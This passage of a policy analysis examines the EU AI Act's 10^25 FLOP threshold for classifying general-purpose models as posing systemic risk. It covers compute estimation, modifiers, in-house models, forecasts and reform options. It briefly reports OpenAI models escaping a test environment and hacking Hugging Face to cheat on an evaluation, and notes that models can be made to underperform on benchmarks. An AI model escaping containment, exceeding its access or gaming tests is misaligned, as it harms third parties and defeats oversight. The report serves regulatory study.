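The total is now 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The rule on discarded samples can determine whether such a model exceeds it. If the developer kept only a tenth of the text and could count only that tenth, the total would be 6.7 × 10^24. The annex's wording would also allow the developer to leave out the compute used to generate the text if it published the text, even though the model would be the same.

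The European Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The true total for the model at 1.03 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from about 0.72 × 10^25 to 1.34 × 10^25. The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so the provider can't subtract the margin to avoid notifying. For the same reason, a provider whose honest estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify, even though the true figure might be above 1.2 × 10^25.

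Two acceptable methods can put a model near the threshold on different sides of it. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties, which makes it harder to choose a method for the result it gives. The April draft had a tighter tolerance of 5%, but only for individual approximations. Providers need to give only two significant figures in the notification, so the provider in this example would report 1.0 × 10^25. That figure would appear to equal the threshold, which the law requires a model to exceed.

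### When another company modifies the model

The Commission considers that a downstream modifier who fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication, in its view, is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. If the fine-tuning is done through the original provider's online service and that provider controls the weights, the modification may count as the original provider's own.

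When the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model is in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 if it is not. This limit can be lower than a third of the actual figure. For example, if a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on modifying the invented 400-billion-parameter model and knows that model's compute, it is well below the limit of 1.2 × 10^25. If it doesn't know the figure, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 and the company becomes a provider.

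If the original model was not classified as posing systemic risk, a modifier who reaches the limit needs to cover only its own changes in its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

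The April draft set the limits as fixed amounts, the same as for a provider's own modifications. The Commission made them relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would have covered small changes to large models and missed bigger changes to small ones.

The final version also omits a draft rule that would have closed a gap. Under that rule, a modifier became the provider of a systemic-risk model if it raised a model's training compute from below 10^25 FLOP to above it, and knew or should have known the original figure. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the company is not a provider under the new indicator. The original provider isn't responsible for the change either. The Commission could still find that the model's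 capabilities had changed significantly, since the one-third test is only an indication.

### Models that never leave the company

The Act imposes duties on providers who place a model on the EU market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act separately excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff might therefore conclude that the Act doesn't apply to it.

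In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service the company offers to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. In later answers to questions, the Commission wrote that internal use counts "at least if" one of these conditions holds, so other internal uses may count too.

Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses that meet neither condition, except for models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission repeated in 2024 that the exemption doesn't cover these models. It's uncertain how much legal force this exception has, because it appears only in a recital, and under Article 3 a company places a model on the EU market by supplying it for distribution or use there.

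Whether the Act covers models kept in-house became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. She considers the issue especially important because AI companies increasingly use their own systems for AI research, possibly including developing their next models.

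Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives the opposing reading. It treats the research exclusion and the definition of "placing on the market" as a structural gap, because legislators were thinking of finished models and the models in the incident were still in internal testing. But it accepts that the law is open to interpretation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) falls between the two readings. It argues that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

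While the dispute was still unresolved, the AI Office sent OpenAI a request for information after finding the documents that the company had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such a request doesn't establish that the Act covers the model.

The research exclusion is strongest for a model that staff only test. It is weaker if they also use the model to write code or training data for a commercial product, because that work could be essential to a service. Under the Commission's guidelines, an internal model is the same model as one that OpenAI already sells in the EU if both come from the same pre-training run. The research exclusion would then no longer apply, since it covers only the time before a model reaches the market. The AI Office would need to see the company's training records to know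 whether the two share a pre-training run.

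## Whether a compute threshold picks out the right models

The case for the threshold depends on four premises. Training compute has to track a model's capabilities, and capabilities have to track systemic risk. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to separate the most advanced models from the rest. Finally, someone has to be able to correct any misclassifications. Critics have questioned all four premises, and the evidence is strongest for the link between compute and capability.

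### Compute and capability

In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token of a text. The link is weaker for useful tasks. Compute gives some indication of a model's average score across many benchmarks, but it does not reliably predict how well the model will do at any one task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, tested how closely training compute and benchmark scores are related. It took models whose training compute was known and estimated that figure from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate based on its scores was 2.0 × 10^25. Compute can therefore distinguish models whose totals differ tenfold, but it is a poor guide when they differ by a factor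 of two or three, and any single cut-off will misplace some of the models near it.

The main arguments on both sides date from 2024. Sara Hooker argued that compute was becoming a less predictable guide to capability, since smaller models often outperformed larger ones and much of the progress came from better data and training techniques. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. The study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, answers Hooker point by point. They accept that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute, but reply that companies have tended to spend the savings on bigger training runs. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so new capabilities still tended to appear first in the largest models.

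That reply would fail if companies stopped scaling up pre-training and instead improved their existing models with later training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. Others were less sure, particularly after the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* nevertheless argued that the race to scale up pre-training was not over.

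DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far a strong model can fall below the threshold. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that later training made up about 20% of R1's compute, which would put the total at roughly 4 × 10^24, still less than half the threshold.

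Lowering the threshold to catch an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 would also catch weaker models. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered V3, but also Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Erben and colleagues would instead have the Commission designate efficient models individually.

Distillation adds to the problem because the Commission's counting rules leave out the compute used to train the parent model. Another gap is the compute used when a model is run. A reasoning model produces long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and its results improve with more compute for those steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-based regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to compute used at this stage. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of thresholds for developers because they expect downstream firms to adopt the techniques that use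 it. This argument is unconvincing for reasoning models because the company that trains one usually also runs it and decides how much compute each answer gets.

### Capability and risk

The link between capability and risk is harder to test. Erben and colleagues concede that it "remains poorly understood" and can change as society builds defences against dangerous capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the threshold's ability to separate high-risk from lower-risk models as an unverified assumption.

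The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gives some support to the link between training compute and risk. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. A much weaker model could hardly have done this. But the models also needed tools and a route to the internet, neither of which affects the amount of compute used in training.

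Training that barely adds to a model's compute total can also affect its capabilities. Erben and colleagues examine a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. The technique made little difference to average benchmark scores, but they warn that such methods can considerably strengthen specific capabilities that bear on systemic risk.

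The threshold may also miss specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. Annex XIII supports this argument by listing biological sequences among the types of data to consider. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude models that can do only one kind of task, so ESM3 might not be a general-purpose model. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had disclosed. In practice, the presumption covers large language models and a few video generators.

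Compute also does not measure how many people use a model, so a compute threshold cannot pick out a modest model that does harm because it is widely used.

Defenders of the threshold can accept most of these points. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" and argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. A regulator can also estimate a model's compute before the model exists, whereas evidence about its tools, users and harms arrives later. This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to examine, but a weaker one for imposing the full set of duties based on compute alone, which the Act does unless the provider rebuts the presumption.

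*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) tries to narrow that gap by reading the Act to require both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). This reading fits the exception in Article 52(2) for models that present no systemic risk, but not the wording of Article 51(1), which classifies a model as soon as it meets either of two conditions.

### How many models the threshold covers

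Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it cannot rule out. The list includes no model released after mid-2025, so the true number is now almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a similar count of over 30 models as of June 2025.

Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI* put the number of models at 12 in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* put it at more than 30 and said it had more than doubled. The number cannot have risen that way, because Epoch AI itself had already counted more than 30 models in 2025. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the lower figure may be a count of developers mistaken for a count of models. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

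The legal count could also differ from Epoch AI's in either direction. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If some of these models share a pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one. Many of Epoch AI's estimates are also rough. The developer's statement about Inflection-2.5 implied 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI put the model at the threshold because it outperformed its predecessor.

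The listed models now span a wide range, from about 10^25 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, and still include the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the threshold already captured too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

The number of models above the compute threshold will grow quickly, according to two forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends in investment, hardware and the number of notable models released each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the totals to the end of 2028.

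| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |

Erben and colleagues made their own forecast for 10^25 FLOP, covering dates up to August 2026, but its range of 25 to 2,007 models is too wide to plan with.

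The number of companies has grown less than the number of models. The people who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that "about 5-15 providers" would carry the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The 12 developers Epoch AI counted fit that assumption, though some may not sell in the EU. Several, such as Aramco and Inflection, were never among the leaders. Up to 2025, the threshold did reasonably well at covering the companies at the frontier. It did less well at singling out the most advanced models, which are the ones the Act defines as the class.

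### Correcting mistakes

The Act provides three ways to correct the threshold's results: a provider can rebut the presumption, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a delegated act can change the threshold. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently published no designation, no accepted rebuttal and no list of models classified as posing systemic risk. It also did not seem to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold.

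Some of the record may be confidential. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, but it doesn't give the number of notifications or name any model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has notified a particular model, or whether anyone has tried to rebut the presumption.

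Providers must publish summaries of their training data, so in August 2026 AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* could count the published summaries and estimate how many were missing. Nobody outside the Commission can do the same for systemic-risk models until the Commission publishes its list of them.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note seen by MLex, a regulatory news service. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus then left Article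 51 unchanged.

Enforcement has moved faster. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers, demand information, gain access to models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. It prefers to start with dialogue, but about three weeks after gaining these powers it sent its first formal requests for information. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

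In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. These inquiries will reveal little about the threshold, because both companies have models well above it.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan. It also lacks the technical standards that usually support such work. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested them for general-purpose models. Companies can follow the Code of Practice instead, but only a formal standard would give them a legal presumption of compliance.

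It is easier to correct the threshold when it includes a model that doesn't belong in the class than when it misses one that does. The provider of a wrongly included model has the evidence and a strong reason to object, while the provider of a missed model has nothing to gain from pointing out the mistake and, on the Commission's reading, no duty to notify. The AI Office has to find the missed model itself or wait for an alert from the scientific panel. It must also rely largely on what companies report about their compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no regulator has an independent technical way to verify those figures.

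### Options for changing the test

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP has advantages, despite its age. Companies know the figure and can plan around it. A low threshold is also more likely to catch an efficient model that rivals the leading ones, and most of the burden falls on companies that already have to assess other models. The drawback is that the number of models in the class keeps growing, while the typical one falls further behind the frontier. If Kumar and Manning are right, the Commission could have between 103 and 306 models to supervise by the end of 2028, unless it removes older ones from the class.

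Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's list suggests that this would have been too high in mid-2025. Of the 25 models for which it gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The presumption would not have covered GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o. By the start of 2027, when Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26, the higher threshold would fit the aim much better. A few years later it would have the same problem as the current one, so the regular reviews matter more than the exact number.

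Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given ability with less and less compute, so a threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability should fall over time. If the aim is to catch the leading models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold.

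The Commission could also set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number than any fixed threshold would give. But companies would find it harder to plan, and a leading developer could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The rule could also include weaker models while leaving out stronger ones. Applied to Epoch AI's list, it would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have included Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 but not Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025.

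Benchmarks would measure capability more directly than compute does and could bring a model such as DeepSeek-V3 into the class. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator can use them only after training, that results depend on how testers phrase the questions, and that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the leading models as scores approach the maximum. These weaknesses matter less if benchmarks supplement the compute threshold, so that regulators use compute to identify likely candidates early and benchmark scores to decide whether a finished model belongs in the class. Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks. A threshold based on training cost would achieve less, because it would measure much the same thing as compute and the Commission would have to adjust it as chips became cheaper.

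Relying more on designation would help with the models that a compute threshold handles worst: efficient models, specialised models and models with enormous reach. The Commission could consider all the criteria in Annex XIII instead of a single number. But each decision would take staff time and have to hold up if challenged in court, and companies would have less warning of which models the Commission might designate. Erben and colleagues argue that a higher threshold is safe because the Commission can designate any dangerous model that falls below it. Their argument is weaker because the Commission has not yet used this power and has set aside its work on the criteria for systemic risk.
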